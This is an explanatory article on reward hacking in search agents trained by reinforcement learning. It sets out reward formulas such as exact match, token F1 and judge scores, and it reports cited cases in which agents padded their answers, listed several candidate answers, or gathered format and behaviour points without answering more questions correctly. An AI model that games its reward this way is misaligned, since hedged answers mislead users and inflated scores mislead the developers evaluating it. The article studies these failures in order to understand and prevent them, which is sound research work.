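# Reward hacking in language-model search agents trained by reinforcement learning

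## How search agents are trained and what their rewards measure

A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning, searching and reading the results before it gives a final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such agents with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an older design that typically retrieves text once and then answers. Many developers now train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a formula or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

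The score used as the reward is a proxy for what the developers want, which is roughly a correct answer based on what the agent found. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward but leaves the agent no closer to that goal, or further from it. For example, an agent may learn to list several answers so that one of them matches the expected answer, or to answer from memory without searching.

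### From question to answer

Much later work uses the agent from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) as its reference. The prompt tells the model to reason whenever it receives new information, to call a search engine if it lacks some knowledge, and to write its final answer between two markers. It does not require the model to search. When the model writes the marker that closes a query, a program pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine, and inserts the top three passages into the text. The model then continues from there. A rollout, meaning one complete attempt, ends when the model gives an answer or has used its four permitted actions.

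One of Jin and colleagues' test questions is "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The gold answer, the reference answer stored with the question, is "McComb, Mississippi". This is a multi-hop question because the second query depends on the singer's name, which the first search supplies. The trained agent searched for the fragrance and read a passage that names Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. After a third search, on the location of McComb, it answered correctly. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, since the agent already had everything it needed. We can't tell from the transcript alone whether that search affected the answer.

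They also ran reinforcement learning without a search engine. That model reasoned that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

Search-R1 uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The reward is 1 if that answer matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward gives credit for intermediate steps, such as a good query or a relevant passage.

### How the reward changes the model

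The idea behind the training, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, describe it, is to sample several rollouts and raise the probability of those with higher rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the two usual algorithms, does this by comparison within a group. It samples a handful of rollouts for the same question, five in Search-R1's GRPO runs, and gives each rollout i an advantage:

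Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that one of five rollouts answers the fragrance question correctly and receives a reward of 1, while the other four receive 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of 2 and the others get −0.5 each. The update then makes everything the model wrote in the successful rollout more likely, including its queries and reasoning, and everything it wrote in the other four less likely. If the successful rollout had guessed "McComb, Mississippi" without searching, its advantage would still be 2. The update uses no information about a rollout's quality except the reward, so the agent learns whatever behavior a flawed reward favors.

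Training limits how much each step changes the model in two ways. Once the updated model's probability for a rollout has moved by more than 20 per cent in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective. A penalty also grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the default in Search-R1, uses the same clipped update but takes its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO converged faster and that PPO was more stable. With both methods, they excluded the retrieved passages from the training loss because the model did not generate them. Without that masking, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter model was 0.343 instead of 0.431.

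Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question if all five rollouts earn 0, because every advantage is then 0. Rewards that give partial credit avoid this, but they also reward answers that are partly or wholly wrong.

### The usual models and questions

Most experiments on these agents use the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions (3B and 7B) of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The search engine usually searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The tests use seven question-answering datasets. Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA and PopQA contain mostly single-fact questions, and HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle contain multi-hop ones. Search-R1 trained on NQ and HotpotQA together and tested on all seven. ReSearch trained on MuSiQue alone.

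On this test bed the 7B Search-R1 agent averaged 0.431 exact match, against 0.304 for ordinary RAG and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without search. The basic training method therefore works, and reward hacking in these agents mostly occurs alongside real gains. However, Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so a single answer moves its score by 0.8 percentage points. On TriviaQA, the model without search still scored 0.539, against 0.638 for Search-R1, so it could answer many of the questions from memory.

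### What each reward measures

String-based rewards begin by normalising both texts, for instance by putting them in lower case and removing punctuation. The strictest rule is exact match (EM). As *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines it, for a given answer a and a set of gold answers:

EM = 1 if normalised a equals some normalised gold answer, otherwise 0

Cover exact match (CEM) relaxes equality to containment:

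CEM = 1 if some normalised gold answer appears anywhere inside normalised a, otherwise 0

The remaining string rules count words. Let G be the words of the given answer, T the words of the gold answer and C the words they share. Then:

precision = |C| / |G|

token recall = |C| / |T|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|C| / (|G| + |T|)

When a question has several gold answers, the best score counts. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines G and T as sets, so a repeated word counts once. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the words in each text. The two versions give the same score for short answers but differ when an answer repeats words.

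A judge score comes from a separate language model that grades the answer, with or without the gold answer in view. For short answers it is usually a verdict of right or wrong. For long reports, where no single gold string exists, the judge works through a rubric, a list of weighted requirements:

rubric score = sum of the weights of the satisfied requirements / sum of all weights

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) calls this quantity rubric recall. The name is apt because the quantity rises with each requirement a response covers and does not fall when the response also contains a lot of poor material.

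Retrieval recall looks at the evidence instead of the answer:

retrieval recall = 1 if the gold answer appears in any passage the agent retrieved, otherwise 0

A format reward is given for well-formed output, such as queries and answers inside the correct markers. Developers seldom use it alone. ReSearch uses the answer's token F1 as the reward when it is above 0, and otherwise gives 0.1 if the format is correct. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) combines exact match (EM) with a format weight λ. A correct answer gets 1 if well formed and 1 − λ if not, while a wrong answer gets λ if well formed and 0 if not. A further variant adds 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer when retrieval recall is 1.

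The table shows scores for three possible answers to the fragrance question, assuming that each rollout is well formed and retrieved the passage on Britney Spears's birthplace. λ is 0.2, the weight that the empirical study used for 3B models. The judge scores are what a competent judge who sees the gold answer should give.

| Reward | "McComb, Mississippi" | "Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi" | "Jackson, Mississippi" |
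|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CEM | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Token F1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Judge score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrieval recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EM with format weight | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| EM with format weight and retrieval bonus | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The full sentence is correct but scores 0 under EM. Its token F1 is 4/9 because five of its seven words are not in the gold answer. The wrong city scores higher because it shares one word of two. CEM and token recall give the sentence full credit, and would still do so with fifty more words attached. With the format weight, right and wrong answers in the last two columns earn the same reward. The empirical study set this weight, λ, to 0.4 for 7B models, so a well-formed wrong answer earns 0.4, or 0.5 if the gold string appeared in the search results.

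ReSearch scored the same answers by EM and by a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its 7B instruction-tuned agent reached 43.5 per cent on HotpotQA by EM and 63.6 per cent by the judge. Part of the gap surely comes from correct answers that EM rejected because they were worded differently. Another part may come from wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the two totals don't show how much each contributes.

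Adding terms to a reward therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that every extra component gives the model something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they give it fewer things to exploit.

### "Exact match" does not always mean exact match

The names of these rules are not used consistently. Sun and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments an "exact match" reward led the model to write excessively long answers, which raised the chance of including the correct one. Under the EM formula above, this would not raise the reward, since a single extra word lowers a correct answer's score from 1 to 0. The observation makes sense only if the training reward was some form of containment rule, in effect CEM. Yet the same work defines exact match strictly when evaluating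 its finished agents.

*R1-Searcher* (2025) trained a Qwen2.5-7B model with EM, CEM and F1 as separate rewards and found that, contrary to the ZeroSearch remark, EM produced shorter responses than the other two. Another paper calls the containment rule accuracy, and the empirical study calls it substring exact match. Readers can tell which rule an "exact match" reward uses by checking whether adding one word to a correct answer would lose the reward.

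### When a high score counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal definition concerns pairs of rewards. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected totals that a policy, here a way of behaving, collects under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

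J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from one policy to another can increase one reward and decrease the other. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second robot's work is worth twice as much. Similarly, on the fragrance question, the incorrect answer "Jackson, Mississippi" earns a higher token F1 than the correct full sentence.

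Skalse and colleagues also prove that, across all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant. Every useful reward for a search agent is therefore hackable in principle, but this is weak evidence that any particular agent has hacked its reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines a policy as hacking a proxy when optimising the proxy brings the true reward below what a base policy achieves. For a search agent, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning, which is easy to beat. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) started from a model with an average EM of 0.092, and even the worst of their three rewards raised it to 0.271. An agent can triple its accuracy while learning to pad its answers, and this definition would not count the padding as hacking.

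A working test for reward hacking in search agents has three conditions: the reward rises during training, an independent measure of the goal does not rise with it, and some behaviour visible in the rollouts explains the gap. Finding an independent measure is the hardest part. For an agent trained on CEM, strict EM or a judge model is enough, because both can penalise answers that CEM accepts. If the goal includes a grounded answer, one that depends on and is supported by the retrieved text, measuring correctness alone is not enough.

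The runs of Jayadas and colleagues show why the independent measure matters. They trained the same small model with EM, with token F1, and with token F1 plus ReSearch's floor of 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers. In one set of runs, the version with the floor reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches in training, 20.5 per cent. The EM version peaked at a reward of 0.216 with 21.6 per cent exact matches. Most of the difference in reward was there from the start, because the floor gives credit for formatting. At the first measurement, all three versions had between 4.5 and 4.8 per cent exact matches, but the reward with the floor was already two and a half times the EM reward. The agent with the floor still learned the task, averaging 0.307 on test questions against 0.271 for the EM agent at the matched stage of training. Its higher reward therefore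 mostly reflected a more generous scale rather than hacking, and reward levels are comparable only within one reward function.

An ordinary error does not meet the first part of the test. The answer "Houston" was wrong and earned no reward, so training discouraged it. In the rollouts that Jayadas and colleagues inspected, the most common failure was also an ordinary error, in which the agent did not identify the entity that links one hop to the next. Answering "Jackson, Mississippi" once is an ordinary error too, although token F1 gives it partial credit. It becomes hacking if the agent learns to name a likely state regardless of the evidence because that is an easy way to get half the reward.

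A hacked run has a healthy-looking reward curve, so unstable training, in which the reward falls along with everything else, is not reward hacking either. In Search-R1, the reward collapsed in the GRPO runs after many steps. In the empirical study, a 7B reasoning model collapsed under GRPO and ended at an average exact-match score of 0.100, while PPO brought the same model to 0.344.

### How strong the evidence is

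Claims of reward hacking in search agents rest on four grades of evidence, the weakest of which is a passing remark by developers. Examples are the ZeroSearch comment on long answers and the statement in *R1-Searcher* that its format rules were repeatedly refined to deal with instances of reward hacking. Such remarks are good evidence that the developers saw a problem and changed the reward because of it. However, they don't include rates of reward hacking, and in the ZeroSearch case even the rule that the model exploited is uncertain.

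A training curve is better evidence because it shows the reward diverging from the goal over time. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a search agent for medical questions, plots a run in which the reward was a correctness score plus a format score. The format score climbed steadily while correctness oscillated without a clear trend, even though format made up only a small fraction of the total. When the developers rewarded format only if the answer was correct, both scores rose. Correctness can also stall because the questions are hard, but the second run suggests that the reward design contributed. Still, these are training scores, and they don't show what the agent wrote.

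When training runs differ only in their reward, differences in behaviour can be attributed to the reward. Jayadas and colleagues trained with three rewards, using three random seeds for each, and kept the model, data, prompt, search engine and optimiser settings the same. At the matched stage of training, the EM reward came last at every seed. If the reward made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 27 for a reward singled out in advance, and 1 in 9 for any one of the three. They chose the best checkpoints using the same questions on which they report results, and they say only one of the three gaps is clearly larger than the distortion this causes. The effect of a reward change can also reverse between models. In the empirical study, adding the format weight under PPO raised the 3B base model's score from 0.303 to 0.389 but lowered the 7B instruction-tuned model's score from 0.385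 to 0.370.

Changing what an agent reads gives the strongest evidence about whether its answers are grounded in the retrieved text. In the empirical study, Jin and colleagues trained one agent with a search engine that returned random passages. The agent soon stopped searching. Its average EM was 0.241, compared with 0.430 for an agent trained with the best search engine, but it still reached 0.494 on TriviaQA. Those correct answers cannot have come from the retrieved text. Because the passages were random during training, the experiment shows what an agent learns when searching is useless. Testing whether an ordinary agent uses its search results requires changing the passages after training and checking whether its answers change.

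## Long answers and lists of candidate answers

The simplest exploits change only the final answer. An agent that stops searching while still uncertain can give only its best candidate. Instead, it can list several candidates, or surround one with extra text, so that the gold answer is more likely to appear in its response. Some rewards score the longer answer higher, even though the agent has no more information.

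### What a second candidate earns

Suppose a question asks for someone's birthplace, and the agent's two candidates are Paris, which is right with probability 0.4, and Lyon, which is right with probability 0.3. Answering "Paris" gives an expected reward of 0.4 under every string-matching rule, because a one-word answer either matches a one-word gold answer or shares no words with it.

If the agent answers "Paris, Lyon", the reward depends on the rule. EM gives 0 because the list never matches a single city name. CEM and token recall give 1 whenever either city is right, so the expected reward is 0.7. Under token F1, a list that contains the right city has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3 and the expected reward is 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.47.

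| Reward | "Paris" | "Paris, Lyon" | When adding Lyon raises the expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.40 | 0 | Never |
| Token F1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | When Lyon is more than half as likely as Paris |
| CEM or token recall | 0.40 | 0.70 | Always |
| Judge that accepts lists | 0.40 | 0.70 | Always |
| Judge that rejects lists | 0.40 | 0 | Never |

The condition for F1 takes one line to derive. With probabilities p₁ for Paris and p₂ for Lyon, naming Paris earns p₁ and naming both earns 2(p₁ + p₂)/3. The list is worth more when

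2(p₁ + p₂)/3 > p₁, which simplifies to p₂ > p₁/2

More generally, if k one-word candidates have probabilities that add up to S, listing them all earns an average reward of 2S/(k + 1). Adding another candidate with probability p raises that average if p > S/(k + 1). A third city would need a probability above 0.7/3, or about 0.23. F1 therefore favors short lists of strong candidates, whereas under recall, adding any candidate that might be right raises the average reward.

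Small changes in wording can determine whether a list has a higher expected reward than a single answer. If the agent writes "Paris or Lyon", the extra word lowers the F1 of a list that contains the correct answer to 1/2, and the expected reward falls to 0.35. That is less than the expected reward for "Paris" alone, so the agent gains from listing the two cities only if it leaves out "or".

Words shared between candidates also affect whether a list raises the expected score. Suppose the candidates are "McComb, Mississippi" and "Jackson, Mississippi". Naming the wrong one scores 0.5 because "Mississippi" still matches, while "McComb, Jackson, Mississippi" scores 0.8 whichever city is right. The list has a higher expected score than the likelier city alone only if the less likely city is more than two thirds as likely as the other.

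Format rewards can also change the threshold, depending on how they combine with F1. The ReSearch reward gives 0.1 to a well-formed answer with no matching words, so a single wrong guess still receives some reward. This raises the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.59 of the leading candidate's probability. A reward of 0.9 × F1 + 0.1 for every well-formed answer leaves the threshold at 0.50.

GRPO complicates this, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose that four of five rollouts answer "Paris" and one answers "Paris, Lyon", with F1 as the reward:

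- If Paris is right, the four earn 1 and the list earns 0.67, which gives the list an advantage of −2.
- If Lyon is right, the four earn 0 and the list earns 0.67, which gives it an advantage of 2.
- If neither is right, every advantage is 0.

The list's average advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, although its expected reward is higher than that of "Paris". If two rollouts instead answer "Paris", two answer "Lyon" and one lists both, the list's average advantage is about 0.21, compared with 0.06 for "Paris". GRPO with an F1 reward therefore discourages lists when an agent nearly always picks the same candidate and encourages them when its answers vary across rollouts. Under token recall, no answer in either group scores higher than the list of both cities, so the list's advantage is never negative.

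### Padding and enumeration in training

In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) compared three rewards and saw agents in training both pad their answers and list candidate answers. Their method first trains a model to fill gaps in Wikipedia paragraphs with the help of a search engine, then trains it on ordinary questions. Half of the reward is for correct format and half for the answer. For the answer half, they tried token recall, token recall with a penalty for long answers, and a score of 0 or 1 from a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They trained a 7B Qwen model with each and tracked its response length, its token recall and its score from a Qwen 72B judge on held-out questions.

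The agent trained on token recall wrote much longer answers that included a lot of irrelevant information. The length penalty shortened the answers substantially, but the agent then listed candidate answers within the allowed length. The agent trained with the judge reward had a judge score 34.71 points higher than the recall agent and 19.48 points higher than the agent with the length penalty.

The formula for the penalty explains the enumeration. Wu and colleagues defined the answer reward as

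token recall − α × min(max(log₂(answer length / (β × gold length)), 0), γ)

with α = 0.2, β = 8 and γ = 4. The logarithm is zero or negative until the answer is eight times as long as the gold answer, and the formula turns negative values into zero. Answers up to that length therefore cost nothing. If the gold answer is one word, the agent can list eight one-word guesses and collect the full reward when any of them is right.

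Once an answer is more than eight times as long as the gold answer, each further doubling of its length lowers the reward by 0.2. A ninth one-word guess lowers it by 0.2 × log₂(9/8), or about 0.03, so adding the guess still raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 3 per cent chance of being right. The penalty stops growing at 0.8, when the answer is 128 times as long as the gold answer. It therefore discourages very long answers but barely affects short lists. A stricter setting such as β = 1 would subtract 0.2 for a two-word list, lowering the expected reward of "Paris, Lyon" from 0.7 to 0.5, which is still more than the 0.4 for "Paris" alone.

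The judge scores need care because a Qwen 72B model supplied both the training reward for one agent and the evaluation scores for all three. An agent trained on a judge's scores should do well when a similar judge grades it, even if its answers are no better. The judge-trained agent's 19.48-point lead over the penalised agent may therefore reflect both better answers and a good fit to that judge. The gap between the two recall-based agents doesn't have this problem, since neither trained against a judge. Based on the published gains, the length penalty raised the score by about 15.2 points, which is good evidence that padding damaged the answers, at least by the judge's standard.

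Wu and colleagues plot recall and the judge score for all three agents, but not strict EM, which would have given a check that doesn't depend on a judge. They report observing enumeration but don't say how many answers were lists. Their main results, which compare the finished agents with earlier methods, still use token recall. They trained those agents with the judge reward, so the agents had no direct incentive to pad their answers. But recall doesn't penalize padding by any agent in the comparison, so a difference of a few points could partly reflect longer answers.

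### Which rule encourages long answers

Sun and colleagues attributed the overlong answers in ZeroSearch to "exact match", but their rule was probably containment, under which answering "Paris, Lyon" raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.7. They replaced the rule with F1, which they also used for every reinforcement learning method in their later comparisons, including the Search-R1 baseline, so those comparisons can't show the effect of changing the reward.

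*LeTS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an F1 reward on the grounds that exact match is known to induce reward hacking, and cites *R1-Searcher* for this. However, *R1-Searcher* describes the problem for cover exact match (CEM). With that reward, the model often gave long responses that included the correct answer among extraneous information.

*R1-Searcher* also gives test scores for agents trained with EM, CEM or F1 as the reward. The EM and CEM rewards were 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, while the F1 reward was the F1 score itself. The table gives the test scores on three multi-hop datasets, in per cent. Except in the last row, each cell lists the EM, CEM and F1 scores in that order.

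| Test set | Agent trained on EM | Agent trained on CEM | Agent trained on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 55.0 / 62.0 / 69.3 | 53.4 / 65.0 / 68.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 / 71.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.0 / 29.0 / 30.0 | 51.8 / 59.2 / 61.7 | 55.4 / 63.6 / 63.7 |
| Bamboogle | 24.8 / 28.0 / 33.2 | 46.4 / 54.4 / 59.0 | 45.6 / 52.8 / 57.7 |
| Average CEM | 39.7 | 59.5 | 60.6 |

The F1 agent has the highest average and the EM agent is far behind. *R1-Searcher* suggests that EM is too strict for open-ended questions. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA the EM agent scored 29.0 under both EM and CEM, so its wrong answers didn't contain the gold answer. Strict grading of the test answers therefore can't explain its low score there. The agent more likely learned too little during training, perhaps because so few early attempts matched the gold answer exactly. On HotpotQA the EM agent was only 3 points behind the F1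 agent by EM, and slightly ahead of the CEM agent.

The table also gives a rough estimate of padding, because an answer that passes CEM but fails EM contains the gold answer along with something else. Averaged over the three datasets, such answers make up 9.0 per cent of the CEM agent's output, 7.6 per cent of the F1 agent's and 3.4 per cent of the EM agent's. This is the order expected from how the rewards are calculated, but the difference between CEM and F1 is small, and on Bamboogle it is a single question. The estimate also leaves out long answers that are wrong.

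One reason for the small difference may be R1-Searcher's format rule, which allows only a short final answer between the answer markers. Breaking the rule loses 2 points, more than the 1 point a correct answer earns. The R1-Searcher paper doesn't report a CEM run without this rule, so the effects of the answer reward and the format penalty can't be separated.

Neither EM nor F1 is clearly the better training reward on this evidence. EM removes the incentive to list several answers, but it produced a much weaker agent than F1 in these runs. F1 gives partial credit, but it also rewards adding a second candidate that is close to the first, and F1 training can collapse.

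### Lists and judge models

A judge model can recognise that "56,000" and "56000" are the same number, which EM and F1 often can't. Whether it removes the incentive to list depends on its instructions. Suppose q is the probability that the judge accepts a list containing the right answer. If there is a 0.7 chance that the answer is Paris or Lyon, listing both earns 0.7q on average. That is more than the 0.4 for the better single guess if q is above 0.57. With k equally likely candidates, one of which is right, listing them all earns more than guessing one when q is above 1/k. An agent with eight such candidates therefore gains from listing them even if the judge accepts only one such list in seven. The judge must reject lists most consistently on the questions where the agent knows least.

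The judge prompt that *R1-Searcher* uses for evaluation has no instruction about lists. A prediction is correct if it "fully aligns with the meaning and key information" of the gold answer. If the gold answer is "Paris", a judge could reasonably accept or reject "Paris, Lyon", which includes the key information but also a contradictory city. R1-Searcher's other headline metric, CEM, accepts any list that contains the gold answer, so neither metric reliably lowers an agent's score for hedging.

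Wu and colleagues use two prompts for judging responses. When they select worked examples for supervised training, they give the judge the question, the correct answer and the response, and it decides whether the response is correct. That prompt has no rule about lists either. Their prompt for the reinforcement learning reward is much longer and covers lists. In one of its examples, the question is about the names of Barack Obama's children. An answer that gives the right names along with "Susan" and "Einstein" is marked incorrect, and the prompt includes listing multiple answers as a reason for rejection.

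Under the longer prompt, an answer can still express some uncertainty and count as correct. For example, an answer is accepted if it says that most people would name Malia and Sasha but that the writer isn't sure. An answer can also give both the daughters' formal names and the names they commonly use, but it can't add a rival candidate. This rule is sensible, because readers learn something from an expression of doubt and the answer still commits to one claim.

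The prompt also rules out partial credit. If the question asks for the original members of the Beatles, naming two of the four is incorrect. Without this rule, an agent could collect part of the reward by naming only the members it was most likely to get right. Applying both rules requires distinguishing separate requirements in a gold answer from different names for the same thing. Wu and colleagues put separate requirements in different parentheses and alternative names in the same ones. The judge's treatment of lists therefore depends on how carefully someone annotated the question.

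Wu and colleagues saw enumeration under the length penalty but not under the judge reward, which they report dealt with reward hacking effectively. Their comparison changes both the type of reward and the rule on lists, so it doesn't show whether a judge with a looser prompt would have produced the same result.

Agreement between judge models is weak evidence that they handle lists correctly. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* found that replacing an F1 reward with verdicts from a small model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, produced a much better agent, as evaluated by the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash. The two models agreed on 97.62 per cent of 1,176 answers, and the researchers examined the 28 disagreements by hand. The small model was too lenient in 4 and too strict in 11, while the larger model was too strict in 13. The researchers also checked 100 of the larger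 model's verdicts and found strong agreement with their own judgement. These checks support using small models to judge ordinary short answers. They reveal little about lists, because two models that both accept a list would count as agreeing, and a random sample may contain few lists. Judge models also have weaknesses unrelated to lists, such as accepting persuasive but wrong answers.

### Questions with several right answers

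A rule that rejects every list would also reject some good answers. One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, released music on more than one label. The gold answer is Warner Music Group, which owns Warner Bros. Records, but Sony Music Entertainment, which owns Columbia Records, is also right. An agent that finds both earns 1 under EM if it answers "Warner Music Group", but 0 if it answers "Sony Music Entertainment" or gives both.

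This example comes from *A²Search* by Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), who built a training method for such questions. They ran five existing search agents 16 times on each of 49,938 questions from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and NQ, and collected the answers that differed from the gold answer. If an agent never found the gold answer to a question in its 16 attempts, they assumed the question was too hard for it and discarded its alternatives. Four commercial models then judged whether the retrieved evidence supported each remaining alternative, and the researchers kept those that at least three models accepted. Human checkers agreed with 96 of a sample of 100 accepted answers.

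They found alternative answers for 19.0 per cent of the questions overall, and for 27.6 per cent in MuSiQue, 19.3 per cent in NQ and 7.2 per cent in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some cases depend on how precise the answer should be. For example, the gold answer to a question about where a person died is "Constantinople", but the agents also found "Çırağan Palace", which is in Constantinople. In other cases the question is vague, such as one asking how the music of two electronic musicians is similar.

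These cases change what the probabilities in the arithmetic above mean. When the agent considers Paris and Lyon as a birthplace, 0.4 and 0.3 are its estimates of which city is correct, and at most one is. When it considers Warner and Sony, it may be sure that both are right and uncertain only about which one the annotator wrote down. A string reward with a single gold answer gives the same score to a list that hedges between the two cities and a list that honestly names both companies.

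Differences in wording cause a simpler version of the same problem. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* records a case in which the answer "Second" earned an F1 of 0 because the gold answer was "2". An agent that wrote "2, Second" would earn 0.67. This list misleads nobody, but an agent that learns to write it has adapted to the scoring rule without getting better at finding answers.

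Zhang and colleagues addressed both problems by extending the set of gold answers, with different wordings grouped as aliases, and by counting whole answers instead of words. If an agent gives n answers, h of which match one of the m gold answers, its answer-level F1 is 2h / (n + m). The reward is then:

- 0 if the format is invalid, which includes rollouts without a successful search
- 0.1 if the format is valid but no answer matches
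- 1 − 0.4 × (1 − answer-level F1) if at least one answer matches

This reward sets a fair threshold for adding a second answer when the agent is already sure of one. Suppose the agent knows that Warner is a gold answer and gives Sony a probability r of being one too. If Sony is a gold answer, naming both earns 1 and naming only Warner earns 0.87. If it isn't, naming both earns 0.87 and naming only Warner earns 1. The agent should therefore add Sony only if r is above one half, which is close to what an honest respondent would do.

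On paper, this reward encourages hedging more than the F1 reward it replaces. In the birthplace example, there is one gold answer, and the agent doesn't know which city it is. Answering "Paris" has an expected reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, while naming both Paris and Lyon has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.64. Adding Lyon raises the expected reward whenever it is more than about 0.17 times as likely as Paris, compared with 0.5 under plain F1. A list of any length that contains the gold answer earns at least 0.6, while a single wrong answer earns 0.1.

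The trained agents listed fewer answers than this suggests. The 7B agent averaged 1.51 answers per question over the test sets, and the 3B agent averaged 1.23. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO, which can discourage lists in the way described earlier. In their training curves, answer-level F1 also rises steadily along with recall, whereas an agent that only made its lists longer would eventually lose precision.

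The 7B agent probably still hedges sometimes, listing several answers when only one is right. Zhang and colleagues applied their verification method to the multi-hop test sets and found alternative answers for 8 to 19.7 per cent of the questions. Even if one question in five had several valid answers, the agent would have to give three or more answers to each to reach its average number of answers per question while giving a single answer to the rest. But the verification may have missed valid alternatives, because its three-vote requirement removed more than 90 per cent of the candidates.

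Zhang and colleagues also trained a second agent, SinSearch, on the same questions with only the original gold answers. On the four multi-hop datasets, its 7B version averaged 44.4 per cent in answer-level F1, compared with 48.4 per cent for the A²Search agent. When they pooled SinSearch's answers from three rollouts into one list, its score rose to 46.0. Pooling doesn't improve the answers themselves, so listing alone can raise this metric by 1.6 points. Part of A²Search's 4-point lead may therefore come from naming more candidates.

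The results are more persuasive on AmbigQA, a version of NQ in which people wrote down each question's different valid answers, 2.1 on average. A²Search scored 48.1 per cent there, against 44.6 for SinSearch and 45.1 for SinSearch with three pooled rollouts. It also slightly outscored an agent trained on AmbigQA itself, which reached 47.5. Pooling raised SinSearch's score by only half a point, so most of A²Search's lead must come from naming alternatives that the annotators also considered right.

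Another way to handle ambiguous questions is to remove them. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* describes using Gemini-2.5-Pro to filter out questions that were badly formed or whose gold answers were wrong or left out valid alternatives. One of the rejected questions asks where in Thailand *The Beach* was filmed. Its gold answer is the island of Koh Phi Phi, but the crew also filmed in Phuket, Bangkok and Khao Yai National Park.

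Once these questions are removed, a judge can reject every list of rival candidates without penalising honest answers. But the filter removed 62 per cent of the original training questions and reduced Bamboogle from 125 questions to 83. An agent trained on the remaining questions also gets no practice at recognising when a question has more than one answer.

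## Missing answers, repeated tags and invented search results

Padding an answer or listing several candidates raises the reward. Researchers sometimes describe other strange behaviours as exploits too, though these may not raise the reward at all. Search agents have stopped giving final answers, filled their rollouts with empty reasoning blocks, and invented search results.

### Telling a collapse from a hack

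Training collapse is a large and lasting fall in the reward. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measure it against the peak, which is the run's highest average reward. After the reward first comes within 2 per cent of the peak, collapse begins at the first step from which it stays below 80 per cent of the peak for five steps in a row. By this measure, a 7B agent they trained with GRPO and an F1 reward collapsed at step 58 of 205, and a 3B agent at step 292 of 410.

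*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small training projects, describes a run that was hacked and then collapsed. The reward for this 4B search agent was a weighted sum of answer correctness and terms for good behaviour, such as grounding and economical searching. At about step 500, the agent's exact match on held-out questions averaged about 26.8 per cent. By about step 1,000, the training score had risen to roughly 0.50, but exact match had fallen to about 19.9 per cent. The agent was making about one query per question and scoring about 88 per cent on grounding, so it was collecting the points for behaviour without answering more questions correctly. The run meets all three conditions of the test for reward hacking. At step 1,302 it collapsed as its responses grew too long, and doubling the length limit didn't prevent another collapse.

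To fix this, Verma multiplied the behaviour terms by F1 × sigmoid(F1), which is 0 for an answer with no matching words and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the hacking then stopped. An agent trained on F1 alone instead made many redundant searches, and its run collapsed. In-training checks covered about 36 questions per dataset, so if the two exact-match averages come from such checks, the size of the fall is uncertain.

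### Agents that stop answering

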